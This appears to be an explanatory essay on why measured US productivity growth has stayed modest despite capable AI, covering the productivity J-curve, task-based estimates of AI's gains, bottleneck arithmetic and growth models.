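# What Weak AI Productivity Statistics Say About How Transformative AI Will Be

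## What productivity statistics measure, and two readings of AI's modest gains

Labor productivity is an economy's inflation-adjusted output per hour worked. Over the long run it limits how fast average incomes can rise, so economists use it to judge whether a new technology is making a country richer. They did this with electricity and computers, and are now doing it with artificial intelligence. The results so far are puzzling because AI systems have become very capable, yet output per hour in the United States, where most of the evidence comes from, has grown at an unremarkable pace.

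In the Federal Reserve staff paper *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) cite the apparent resolution of the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, as an example of AI speeding up research. Yet they judge that AI's effect on national productivity has been small, and that the recent pickup in US productivity growth mostly began before generative AI (systems such as ChatGPT that produce text, images or code) had spread. The economist J. W. Mason, quoted in Varun's *What are the barriers to productivity growth at tech companies?* (2026), joked about this mismatch that before AI wipes out humanity or makes work obsolete, perhaps it could "deliver a couple points of faster labor productivity growth."

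### From output per hour to total factor productivity

Output per hour can rise for reasons that have little to do with better technology. *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth* (Sytsma, 2025), a primer from the research organization RAND, splits growth in output per hour into three parts. Labor quality improves when the workforce becomes more educated or experienced. Capital deepening is an increase in capital, such as machines and software, per hour of work. Growth in total factor productivity (TFP), also called the Solow residual after the economist Robert Solow, is whatever growth remains after economists have counted the growth in labor and capital.

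An invented economy shows how the split works. Suppose that output per hour rises in a year from $100 to $102, or 2 percent, while the skills of the workforce stay the same and capital per hour rises by 3 percent. To find how much of the 2 percent came from the extra capital, economists multiply capital's growth by capital's share of national income, on the reasoning that in competitive markets the owners of capital earn roughly what their capital adds to output. With a share of 40 percent:

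- capital deepening: 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 percentage points
- TFP: 2 − 1.2 = 0.8 percentage points

The 0.8 is calculated as a remainder, so it includes the effects of better technology and better management along with every error in measuring output, hours and capital.

One known distortion comes from the business cycle. When demand is strong, firms run their machines for longer and employees put more effort into each paid hour. Output then grows faster than measured inputs, so TFP rises even though production methods have not improved. Utilization-adjusted TFP, which the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco publishes, subtracts an estimate of this effect. If harder use of existing workers and machines explained 0.5 of the 0.8 percentage points of TFP growth in the example, adjusted growth would be 0.3 points.

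Productivity growth can look very different depending on the measure. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* compares labor productivity growth of roughly 2.5 percent over the year to the first quarter of 2026 with growth of 0.07 percent in utilization-adjusted TFP. It concludes that almost none of the boom remains after removing the effect of working people and equipment harder. This overstates the effect of the utilization adjustment, because going from labor productivity to utilization-adjusted TFP also removes capital deepening and labor quality, and new capital raises output even when it doesn't reflect new know-how.

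The distinction between capital and TFP matters for AI because a data center adds to capital per hour as soon as its owner switches it on. If output does not rise to match, the shortfall appears as weaker TFP. Sytsma estimates that capital deepening contributed roughly 0.3 points a year in the 2010s and 0.9 points since 2023, with a much smaller improvement in TFP. A surge of building can therefore raise output per hour for a while without any lasting gain in efficiency. TFP should eventually show whether firms have learned to do more with what they have.

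### General-purpose technologies and Solow's remark

Most inventions raise productivity growth only while they spread. Once every firm that wants the new machine has one, growth falls back to its old rate. Baily, Byrne and colleagues, in *The Potential for Sustained Productivity Impetus from GenAI*, contrast these inventions with general-purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. Each improvement sets off another round of adoption, which is why electricity and the computer could raise growth for many years. Baily and colleagues find suggestive evidence that generative AI is a general-purpose technology, and Carollo and colleagues see all three features in AI. Baily and colleagues also think generative AI may be an "invention in the method of invention", which makes research itself cheaper.

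We can expect a technology in this class to have a large effect, but its membership gives little indication of when. Electric motors reached factories in the 1880s and 1890s, but as Sytsma recounts, US productivity growth did not pick up until the 1920s. Early adopters had replaced a steam engine with an electric one and left the rest of the factory unchanged. The gains came when owners rearranged production around machines that no longer had to stand near a central source of power.

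Computers followed a similar course. Businesses invested heavily in them through the 1970s and 1980s with no visible effect on national productivity, and in 1987 Solow remarked, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." The effect came later, between 1995 and 2004, when US labor productivity grew by nearly 3 percent a year, about twice its rate in the 2010s. In February 2026, Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, adapted Solow's remark to AI: "AI is everywhere except in the incoming macroeconomic data" (Fortune, 2026).

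The two precedents show that weak productivity figures can come before a boom. We can't tell from them how often this happens, since people remember Solow's remark largely because the boom came.

### The normal-technology view

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor draw on this history in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and contrast their view with the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and perhaps superintelligent. They expect AI's economic and social effects to be transformative but slow, unfolding "on the timescale of decades."

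The slowness comes from the number of steps between a laboratory result and a change in how people work. Researchers invent a method, such as the large language model, and companies turn it into products. People then have to learn to use the products well, and finally organizations, and sometimes laws, have to change. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that each step has its own speed limit. In a follow-up essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see the harm the delay does. They also distinguish deployment from diffusion. A company can release a new capability to hundreds of millions of people overnight, yet almost a year after OpenAI released its "thinking" models in ChatGPT, fewer than 1 percent of users turned to them on any given day.

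The speed of technical progress is therefore poor evidence for or against the view. Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted that AI's effects would be gradual even if capabilities kept advancing quickly, so they were puzzled when some readers adopted their position after being disappointed by OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025.

Productivity figures bear on the view more directly, because they reflect the last steps of the chain. In his slides for a World Bank conference, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan used the share of working hours in which people used AI to calculate an implied productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. Even the top of that range is small beside the changes that AI companies forecast.

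More recent statements keep the argument but rely less on statistics. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology and hold that human and organizational change will limit the pace of its effects more than technical progress will. None of the four theses that summarize their position rests on productivity data. In a July keynote, *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", and gave the example of recursive self-improvement, in which AI automates AI research. Statistics gathered before such a discontinuity could not rule it out.

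The economist Carl Benedikt Frey expects less from AI than Narayanan and Kapoor do. In *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (2026), he argues that the world would be fortunate if AI matched even the short productivity boom of the late 1990s and early 2000s. Modest productivity figures are as consistent with his forecast as with a slow transformation on the scale of electricity.

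### The uncounted-investment reading

The rival reading is that the figures are low because they leave out much of what firms are now building. To use AI well, firms must first invest in intangible capital, which means lasting, non-physical assets such as redesigned processes and trained staff. National accounts treat much of this spending as a running cost, so measured productivity is too low at first and too high later, a pattern known as the productivity J-curve. A large change may therefore already be under way, with the payoff still to appear in the data.

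Economists who take this possibility seriously disagree about how far along the curve the economy is. Erik Brynjolfsson, who with two colleagues had forecast in 2017 that AI's payoff would come after a lag, argued in February 2026 that the take-off was now visible. Slok saw no sign of it in the data that month and wrote that there may or may not be a J-curve. Imas had earlier written that the gains measured in individual studies were not yet showing up in the national totals. In March, after a large upward revision to the official figures, he wrote in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that he now believed they were.

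*Now you see it, now you don't* (Khanna, 2026) reports the view of Michael Spence, a Nobel laureate in economics, that the biggest economic transformation in history may barely show up in the statistics. This claim is harder to test than the J-curve, which implies that measured growth will eventually rise. A long enough run of weak figures would therefore count against the J-curve.

The normal-technology view and the uncounted-investment reading both rely on the history of electricity and computers, and both give reason to expect weak productivity figures in the early years. Their supporters disagree about how much has already changed without showing up in the figures, and how soon the remaining changes will come.

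### Two scales of "transformative"

Part of the dispute is about what "transformative" means. In his July keynote, Narayanan called AI transformative "on the scale of the industrial revolution." Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity*, a set of indicators that its researchers update monthly, reserves "transformative AI" for a change that matches or exceeds the Industrial Revolution in importance and takes far less time. Someone can firmly believe that AI is transformative in Narayanan's sense and still think such a rapid change very unlikely.

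The two differ in how much they would add to productivity growth. Chad Syverson, a University of Chicago economist and one of Brynjolfsson's co-authors on the J-curve, wrote in an August 2026 essay that past general-purpose technologies added 1 to 1.5 percentage points to annual productivity growth for a decade or two. Some of AI's boosters speak of 5 to 10 points for a few years, which no one has ever observed across a whole economy. The table adds each range to the 1.5 percent annual growth in US labor productivity during the 2010s.

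| Scale | Annual growth in output per hour | Years for output per hour to double | Level after ten years, compared with no boost |
|---|---|---|---|
| No boost | 1.5% | 47 | – |
| Like past general-purpose technologies (1 to 1.5 extra points) | 2.5% to 3% | 28 to 23 | 10% to 16% higher |
| Outside modern experience (5 to 10 extra points) | 6.5% to 11.5% | 11 to 6 | 62% to 156% higher |

If the larger boost added 10 percentage points a year to growth for only three years, output per hour would end up 33 percent higher than otherwise, a bigger gain than a full decade of the smaller boost would bring. Syverson estimates that productivity has grown about 2.2 percent a year since mid-2022, which is 0.7 points above the rate of the 2010s. That increase is less than even the smaller boost, and he doubts that AI alone started it.

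Industry forecasts vary widely. Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) reports that the AI company Anthropic has published scenarios in which total output grows by 2.4, 5.4 or 15.4 percent a year. Growth in the middle scenario is 3 percentage points higher than in the lowest, a gap twice the largest boost in Syverson's historical range. In the highest-growth scenario, unemployment is 12 percent.

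Syverson explains that economies absorbed the past boosts without lasting harm to total employment because cheaper goods and new products created demand for labor elsewhere. An extra 5 to 10 points a year, however, might displace workers faster than economies can move them into other work. How to prepare therefore depends on which size of boost is coming, and people on both sides cite the productivity figures. Frey cites a 0.2 percent rise in the San Francisco Fed's cyclically adjusted measure against a viral essay entitled "Something Big Is Happening." Brynjolfsson finds signs of a take-off in official data from the same period. If Spence is right, weak figures are not a reason to put off preparing.

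Either mistake would do serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that drastic measures against superintelligence would make matters much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. A government that took weak figures as proof of slow change could have little time to prepare. Investors face a similar choice. A July note from the Federal Reserve (2026) reports that financial markets respond strongly to each change in the story about AI, while output and employment data show only limited signs of a broad transformation.

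## How the productivity J-curve can hide a real gain

The claim that official figures miss a large change rests on a gap in what they count as output. In Syverson's example, statisticians count a new office as output when a firm's employees build one, but if the same employees redesign the organization instead, the accounts usually show only their wages.

### A firm that redesigns its work

Imagine a firm of 100 people who produce $10 million of services a year. To make good use of AI, it takes ten of them off their usual jobs for a year to redesign its processes. The other 90 produce $9 million. All 100 are still on the payroll, so measured output per worker falls by 10 percent, from $100,000 to $90,000. But if the new process is worth the $1 million of services that the firm gave up to get it, true output is still $10 million and productivity has not fallen.

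The next year the ten return to their old jobs and the redesigned firm produces $10.2 million. Measured output per worker rises by 13 percent, while the true rise is 2 percent. Most of the measured increase comes from ten people going back to work that statisticians count. The other $200,000 is a real gain, and it is the return on an asset that cost the firm $1 million. Because official statistics don't include that asset in capital, its return appears as extra output from the same measured inputs and is counted as TFP growth.

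Output per hour and TFP are therefore distorted in different ways. Output per hour doesn't adjust for capital, so it should include the extra $200,000. Its only later distortion is the rebound when people stop building the hidden asset. The missing output makes TFP too low, and the missing input makes it too high.

The hidden part of an investment can be much larger than the visible part. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson note in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* (2019) that firms installing large planning systems almost always spend several times more on process redesign and training than on hardware and software. They also cite a finding that each dollar of a firm's computer capital was associated with about $10 of stock-market value, which suggests that investors saw valuable assets beyond the machines.

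### The size of the error

The chapter turns this reasoning into a formula. It describes an economy that makes ordinary output and new hidden capital, using technology, ordinary capital, hidden capital and labor. A statistician who can see only ordinary output, ordinary capital and labor calculates TFP growth from those. One who could see everything would make two corrections: add the growth in hidden investment to output, and subtract the contribution of the existing hidden capital. The gap between the two calculations is the error:

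measured TFP growth − true TFP growth = (r₂K₂ / Y) × g_K − (zI₂ / Y) × g_I

- Y is measured output.
- K₂ is the stock of hidden capital, and g_K is its growth rate. (K₁ is ordinary capital, which drops out.)
- r₂ is the rental price of hidden capital, or what one unit of it adds to output in a year.
- I₂ is the amount of new hidden capital that firms build in the year, and g_I is the growth rate of that amount.
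- z is the price of one unit of new hidden capital.

The first term makes measured growth too high, because hidden capital helps produce output but isn't counted as an input. The second makes it too low, because firms use labor and machines to build things that aren't counted as output.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues illustrate the formula with a toy economy in which z is 0.3, r₂ is 0.12 and output grows by 5 percent a year from a starting level of 10,000. In year 2, hidden investment rises from 15 units to 80, or by 433 percent. The hidden stock rises from 25 units to 105, or by 320 percent, and output is 11,025. The error for that year is:

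- hidden capital: (0.12 × 105 / 11,025) × 3.2 = 0.37 percentage points
- hidden investment: (0.3 × 80 / 11,025) × 4.33 = 0.94 percentage points
- error: 0.37 − 0.94 = about −0.6 percentage points

The table repeats the calculation for later years. The last column instead uses each year's actual change in investment and in the stock, divided by the previous year's output.

| Year | New hidden investment | Stock of hidden capital | Error using growth rates × year-end levels (points) | Error using actual yearly changes (points) |
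|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 25 | −0.56 | −0.02 |
| 2 | 80 | 105 | −0.58 | −0.09 |
| 3 | 160 | 265 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| 4 | 220 | 485 | +0.19 | +0.07 |
| 5 | 250 | 735 | +0.28 | +0.17 |
| 6 | 220 | 955 | +0.32 | +0.28 |
| 7 | 140 | 1,095 | +0.25 | +0.30 |
| 8 | 100 | 1,195 | +0.15 | +0.17 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,265 | +0.04 | +0.07 |
| 12 | 0 | 1,275 | 0.00 | +0.02 |

Both versions trace a J, but the early dip is six times deeper in the first because the formula is exact only for very small changes, and the toy economy's early changes are enormous. Hidden investment rose by 65 units in year 2, but multiplying its growth rate of 433 percent by the year-end level of 80 gives a rise of 347 units. The example shows the shape of the error well but is a poor guide to its size. The later hump also depends heavily on the generous assumption that a unit of hidden capital costs 0.30 and yields 0.12 a year,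 which pays back the cost in two and a half years.

Measured growth already exceeds true growth in year 4, even though hidden investment doesn't peak until year 5. A pickup in measured TFP therefore doesn't show that firms have finished making these investments.

### Why steady hidden investment hides little

The error in measured productivity growth depends mainly on how fast hidden investment is growing. Suppose firms raise their uncounted spending on redesign and training from 1 percent of an economy's output to 2 percent in one year. Measured growth in output per hour is then about 1 percentage point too low that year. If the share stays at 2 percent the year after, measured output is still about 2 percent too low, but its growth rate is about right.

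The condition for TFP is stricter. In the toy economy, the hidden stock grows each year by the amount firms invest, so measured TFP growth is too low only while hidden investment grows by a larger percentage than the yearly return on hidden capital. That return is 40 percent (0.12 divided by 0.30). Hidden investment doubled in year 3 but grew by only 38 percent in year 4, so measured TFP growth went from too low to too high. Even with a more ordinary return of 15 percent, hidden investment would have to grow by more than about 15 percent a year to hold measured TFP growth down. If firms kept investing the same amount, measured TFP growth would be slightly too high, because the uncounted stock would still be expanding. The error reaches zero in a steady state, where firms only replace hidden capital as it wears out.

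The J-curve can hide only a limited amount of growth for a limited time. To hide one extra point of annual growth in output per hour for five years, uncounted investment would have to rise from nothing to about 5 percent of total output. To hide five extra points a year over the same period, it would have to rise to about 21 percent. The J-curve could plausibly hide the start of a boost like those from past general-purpose technologies, but hiding several years of growth outside modern experience would require firms to put an extraordinary share of the economy's work into uncounted assets.

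Small yearly errors can still add up. *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), by the same three economists, developed the model further and applied it to the intangible capital that firms built around computer hardware and software. According to *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a framework for scoring how much firms could gain from AI, adjusting for this capital raised US TFP in 2017 to 15.9 percent above the official level. If that gap had opened evenly over thirty years, the error in growth would have been about half a percentage point a year. Syverson adds that the understatement can last well beyond a decade, so a few years of low figures are a weak test of whether a J-curve exists. Estimates of how much AI-related investment the accounts now miss vary widely.

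### Self-driving cars

Brynjolfsson and colleagues use self-driving vehicles as an example. The Brookings Institution, a research organization, estimated that companies invested more than $80 billion in them from 2014 to 2017, while few consumers were using them. This investment was spread over three years and totaled about 0.44 percent of US output in 2016. Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculate that if companies built all of this capital with labor that could have made ordinary goods and services of the same value, the investment lowered measured labor productivity by about 0.1 percent a year.

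Whether this slowed measured growth every year depends on when companies spent the money. If their spending started from zero and rose by the same amount each year, it would have lowered measured growth by about 0.07 percentage points in each of the three years, which rounds to the chapter's figure. If they spent the same amount every year, it would have lowered growth by about 0.15 points in the first year and almost nothing after that. The omission is also smaller than $80 billion if some of the money went into research and software, which the US national accounts already count as investment.

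The possible payoff is larger than the cost. About 3.5 million people in US private industry drove vehicles for a living in 2016. If self-driving technology allowed 1.5 million to handle the same workload, the private sector could produce the same output with 120 million workers instead of 122 million. Output per worker would rise by 1.7 percent, or 0.17 percentage points a year if the change took a decade. But according to the chapter, the number of workers would probably rise first, because companies would hire engineers and build vehicles before they needed fewer drivers.

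By 2017 the companies developing self-driving vehicles had built software and know-how that were at least partly missing from the productivity figures. Perfect measurement would have included these assets but shown no saving in drivers' time, because the vehicles were not yet doing the driving.

### Hidden gains and delayed gains

The know-how was a hidden gain, and the saving in drivers' time was a delayed one. Strictly speaking, the J-curve is about hidden gains. It is a measurement error that better accounts could correct today. An implementation lag is a real delay in which firms have not yet bought the new technology or learned to use it. Weak AI-era figures are right for now if gains are delayed, but if gains are hidden, the economy has already built more than the figures show, even if households may not have benefited yet.

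Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat mismeasurement and implementation lags as separate explanations for the slow productivity growth that followed the mid-2000s. They also consider two others: false hopes for the technology, and the possibility that a few firms capture the gains while others waste resources competing for them. They find lags the most convincing explanation and doubt that mismeasurement accounts for much of the slowdown, partly because earlier statistics also missed many of the benefits of new technology.

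Most of their evidence for lags concerns gains that had not yet happened. Computers reached their long-run share of business equipment, about 5 percent, only in the late 1980s, more than 25 years after the integrated circuit was invented. Online shopping made up 0.2 percent of retail sales in 1999, at the height of the excitement, and took about two decades to approach 10 percent. Within firms, the productivity benefits of spending on information technology kept growing for about seven years.

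Hidden and delayed gains often occur together, because redesigning a firm takes time and the work goes uncounted. This may be why writers on AI often treat them as one. Chicago Booth's *Why Hasn’t Technology Sped Up Productivity?* describes the J-curve as an error in measuring TFP, but begins its explanation with the time businesses need to work out how to use new technologies. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* says the return on AI "is there, but delayed", which makes both claims at once. *Forecasting AI-Era Productivity* (2026) calls the J-curve a "temporal" explanation, which makes it sound like only a delay.

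*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) applies the J-curve to software development. It argues that teams have adopted AI tools faster than the habits of specification and checking they need to benefit from them, and so are at the bottom of the curve. It also cites Census Bureau data on early industrial users of AI, most of which were disrupted in the short run before they improved. A disrupted factory does produce fewer goods, and its measured productivity is too low only if the disruption leaves it with know-how worth as much as the lost output.

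That condition applies to the whole J-curve argument, because the formula values every unit of hidden investment at a price, z, as though it had produced something useful. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite evidence that most attempts by firms to transform themselves on this scale fail. If the invented firm had abandoned its new process after a year, the 10 percent fall in output per worker would have been a real loss, and the later rebound would only have returned output per worker to its starting level. Large uncounted spending on AI therefore does not prove that there is a large uncounted gain.

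### A threshold instead of a curve

The J-curve also implies a fairly gradual payoff. A reader's comment beneath Syverson's essay disputes this, using an example Syverson cites, the economist Paul David's account of factory electrification. According to the comment, factories gained nothing while their hidden investment accumulated. Productivity jumped only after the old power system had worn out and the owner rebuilt the whole plant around electric motors.

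David's later work supports much of this. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes a "productivity pause" of about three decades in US manufacturing, when total factor productivity (output relative to capital and labor) grew by less than 1 percent a year. Between 1919 and 1929, it grew by more than 5 percent a year.

They trace much of the change to owners rearranging their factories, which they had put off because replacing a working plant was not profitable. Before the 1920s, most owners who adopted electricity used a "group drive", in which one motor turned a shaft that powered several machines. The "unit drive" gave each machine its own motor. Without heavy overhead shafts, owners could build lighter single-story factories and change one department without stopping the rest of the plant.

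The claim in the comment that factories got nothing before this point is too strong, since early adopters did save on the cost of power. It is also unclear why a threshold in each factory should produce a jump in the national figures, since thousands of factories rebuilding in different years would add up to a gradual rise.

But in the 1920s many factories rebuilt at about the same time, and TFP growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major manufacturing industry groups. David and Wright give reasons that had little to do with the motor itself. Electricity from regional power companies had become much cheaper, and investment conditions were good. Labor had also become expensive, partly because mass immigration from Europe had ended. Hourly industrial wages were 50 to 70 percent higher relative to prices than a decade before. In Britain, where factories also electrified quickly between the wars, TFP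 growth in manufacturing rose only from 0.6 to 1.9 percent a year.

In the toy economy, each unit of hidden capital starts to earn its return as soon as it exists. If a half-finished redesign instead earns nothing, measured productivity stays low for longer and then rises abruptly, and the depth of the dip doesn't indicate how soon the rise will come. Electrification also looks more like a delayed gain than a hidden one, because owners who kept running their old plants were building little capital that the statistics missed.

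According to the comment, it is better to ask what AI's equivalent of the rebuilt factory is than what its productivity curve looks like. In 1999, David and Wright urged similar caution about computers. They thought the history of electricity could show that it was too early to be disappointed, but not that a surge in productivity had to follow.

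## Why large gains on some tasks can leave national output little changed

Even if statisticians could count every hidden asset, they might find that AI had so far raised national output only slightly. A chatbot that halves the time a lawyer spends drafting doesn't shorten the lawyer's time in court, and most of the economy's work is not drafting. The simplest way to estimate the total gain is to multiply the share of the economy that AI affects by the average saving there.

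### The task-share calculation

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, a paper he first circulated in May 2024, made the best-known estimate of this kind. He relied on a version of Hulten's theorem, which applies when AI works by cutting the cost of individual tasks:

gain in TFP = share of the economy in affected tasks × average cost saving in those tasks

If tasks that account for 5 percent of the economy become 20 percent cheaper, the economy saves 1 percent of its costs and can produce about 1 percent more with the same workers and machines.

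Acemoglu filled in the formula by splitting each of its two parts into two numbers. A month later, the economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula in *AI and Growth* (2024) with their own reading of the research, and got a result almost ten times as large.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy in tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks in which using AI pays | 23% | 50% |
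| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 40% |
| Labor's share of value added, adjusted for AI exposure | 57% | 57% |
| **TFP gain over ten years (product of the four)** | **0.7%** | **6.8%** |
| **Extra TFP growth per year** | **0.07 points** | **0.68 points** |

The estimates differ most in exposure. Acemoglu's figure comes from Eloundou and colleagues (2023), who asked whether AI could significantly reduce the time a task takes. Aghion and Bunel preferred Pizzinelli and colleagues (2023), who looked at the abilities that jobs require and found a much larger share exposed. Aghion and Bunel's estimate is weak here because the 60 percent is a share of tasks, and they had to assume that the share of GDP is similar.

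Aghion and Bunel's argument about cost is stronger. Acemoglu's 23 percent comes from Svanberg and colleagues (2024), who studied computer vision and estimated how often replacing human work would be cost-effective at the prices of the time. Using that number for a ten-year forecast means assuming that AI won't get cheaper in that time. Aghion and Bunel instead assumed that computing costs would keep falling by 22 percent a year, which raises the share to about 50 percent.

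Acemoglu estimated the saving in labor costs by averaging a 40 percent gain in a writing experiment and a 14 percent gain among customer-service workers. Aghion and Bunel added a 56 percent gain from an experiment with programmers and replaced the 14 percent figure with the gain of about 25 percent that the customer-service workers reached after a few months.

Aghion and Bunel got a range of 0.07 to 1.24 points a year by setting every input first to the lowest value they considered plausible and then to the highest. Acemoglu's estimate is at the bottom of that range.

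### Which inputs are out of date

AI progress since 2024 has made three of the four inputs out of date, most clearly the one about cost. According to a paper by Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis, whose abstract appears in Taylor (2026), *Summer 2026 Journal of Economic Perspectives Freely Available Online*, the price of machine intelligence has fallen roughly a thousandfold. In the steepest scenario that Svanberg and colleagues considered, costs halve every year and take ten years to fall that far, at which point AI is worth using in about 80 percent of exposed tasks. But besides the price of the model, firms have to pay for fitting AI into their work and checking its output, so the true share could still be well below 80 percent.

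The figures for exposure and labor savings describe the AI systems of 2023, which mostly helped a person who remained in charge of the task. In May 2026 slides for the talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2026) cited a model that did better than any human on a two-hour coding exam set by Anthropic. Systems that can complete whole tasks expose more of the economy and can save more than 27 percent of the labor. Nobody has yet measured these savings across enough occupations to provide a reliable new figure for the formula.

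Even with more generous inputs, the formula doesn't give growth outside modern experience. Aghion and Bunel's highest estimate, 1.24 percentage points a year, is in the middle of Syverson's range for past general-purpose technologies. For the formula to give 5 extra points a year for a decade, AI would have to cut labor costs by almost 90 percent in every task in the economy.

The formula also covers only the production of existing goods and services. *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critique published on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Acemoglu claims to cover AI's whole economic effect but leaves out its most important channel, research and development. Aghion and Bunel also left out research, and said their estimate could be a lower bound as a result. They said it could also be too high, because a few large companies control the data and computing power that AI needs and could keep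 out new competitors.

### Why the last tasks matter most

Multiplying the share of work affected by the proportion of time saved estimates the productivity gain well only when the result is small. Suppose making a product takes 100 hours of work across many tasks, all of which have to be done. If AI makes tasks that took 20 of those hours ten times faster, they take 2 hours and the whole job takes 82. Once workers have moved to the remaining tasks, the same workforce can make 22 percent more (100/82 = 1.22).

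If AI speeds up 90 of the 100 hours instead, they shrink to 9. The job takes 19 hours and output rises to 5.3 times its old level. In general:

output = 1 / Σ (share of work / speed)

The sum runs over all tasks, with each task's share measured before AI arrived and its speed set at 1 if nothing has changed.

Multiplying the share by the saving gives 18 percent in the first case and 81 percent in the second, which correctly measures the work saved on each product. The 18 percent saving is close to the resulting 22 percent gain in output, but the 81 percent saving lets the same workforce produce 426 percent more.

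| Share of work that AI speeds up | Output if that work goes ten times faster | Output if that work takes no time at all |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.2 times | 1.25 times |
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 99% | 9.2 times | 100 times |
| 100% | 10 times | no limit |

In the first row, the total is almost the same whether AI is ten times faster than a person or infinitely fast. The other 80 percent of the work is a bottleneck, or weak link, that limits the total however good AI becomes at the rest. Jones usually illustrates this with the space shuttle Challenger, which was destroyed in 1986 because a rubber seal failed.

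The same arithmetic can produce a long period of slow growth followed by a steep rise. If AI learned each year to do another 2 percent of the original work ten times faster, output would grow by 1.8 percent in the first year and by 3.3 percent in the 25th, when AI would have reached half of the work. It would grow by 6.4 percent in the 40th year and 18 percent in the 50th. Growth speeds up even though AI advances at a constant pace, because each step removes a larger share of the work that is left.

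### How easily one task can stand in for another

The example assumes that every product needs its tasks in fixed proportions. In practice, people can often use more of what has become cheap and less of what hasn't. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily they can do this. If σ is 1 or more, infinite speed on even one task would make output infinite. If σ is below 1, every task is essential and output stays finite.

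Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set σ at 0.3 and ask what would happen if machines did some of the economy's tasks infinitely well. If those tasks account for a share s of GDP, output is multiplied by:

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so infinite software would raise GDP by about 0.9 percent, or by 2 percent if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5. Jones and Tonetti then suppose that AI does half of all paid work, roughly the part that can be done remotely on a computer. That work accounts for a third of GDP, and doing it infinitely well would raise GDP by only 18 percent.

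The 18 percent figure depends heavily on σ. If σ were 0.75, GDP would rise to 3.4 times its old level. The calculation also holds the output of all other tasks fixed, as if displaced workers did nothing else. If they moved into the remaining human jobs and were as productive as the people already in them, the same model would give a gain of about 48 percent. Retraining half the workforce would take many years, so 18 percent may be a fair estimate of the early effect but is probably too low for the eventual one.

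### Spending shifts toward slow-growing sectors

When a product becomes much cheaper, people usually buy more of it but spend a smaller share of their income on it. This weakens its effect on total growth, which is roughly the average of growth in each sector, weighted by spending. Suppose output grows by 10 percent a year in sectors that use AI heavily and by 1 percent elsewhere. If the AI-using sectors receive 20 percent of spending, total growth is 2.8 percent. If falling prices reduce their share to 10 percent, total growth falls to 1.9 percent, even though neither part of the economy has slowed down. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol, who described it in the 1960s.

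*Why transformative artificial intelligence is really, really hard to achieve*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient, gives the example of an economy that produces only think pieces and buildings. Making writing 100 times faster might only double the size of that economy. If the two activities start out equal, writing ends up as about 1 percent of the work, and speeding it up further would add almost nothing.

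Something similar has happened with computers. In a 2025 talk published by the San Francisco Fed, Chad Jones said spending on computers had fallen from about 3 percent of US GDP to 2 percent over 25 years. People bought far more computing power, but its price fell faster than the quantity rose.

### Why Jones expects growth to speed up slowly

To work out how fast the weak links would disappear, Jones and Tonetti first looked at the past. They estimate that since 1950, machines in US private business have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have improved at theirs. But most productivity growth also depended on machines taking over more tasks. If the set of automated tasks had stayed as it was in 1950, US TFP growth from then to 2023 would have been 87 percent lower.

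These estimates depend on a fragile measurement, which Jones and Tonetti themselves call "heroic." They asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far firms had automated each one over the decades. If automation went half as fast as the tool estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

They then simulated the future with a model in which machines also do a growing share of research. New ideas improve the machines, which then take over more tasks. This raises output, which funds more research. They ran the model with two assumptions about how fast machines improve.

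In the slower version, machines improve as they have in private business since 1950. Growth in income per person rises from 2 percent a year to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13 percent higher than it would have been at a constant 2 percent. Yet the same economy is heading toward extremely fast growth. Its long-run growth rate is:

g = Φn / (1 − Φ)

Here n is population growth, which they set at 1 percent, and Φ measures how strongly extra output feeds back into further growth through research and automation. With their estimate of 0.95 for Φ, long-run growth is 19 percent a year. The economy takes far more than a century to reach that rate because people still do the slowest tasks. Long-run growth is also very sensitive to Φ, and would be 9 percent if Φ were 0.90.

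Long-run growth depends on whether people must always do some of the work. If machines can never do 3 percent of tasks, growth eventually falls to about 0.5 percent a year, the rate at which people get better at those tasks. If machines can do everything, growth accelerates without limit. In the slower version of the model, these two paths are indistinguishable for the next 75 years.

In the faster version, machines throughout the economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth starts at 4.2 percent in 2020, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. In Jones's updated figures from May 2026, growth reaches 13 percent in 2040. The US economy has not followed this path so far. Jones and Tonetti regard their two versions as extremes and think the future will likely fall between them.

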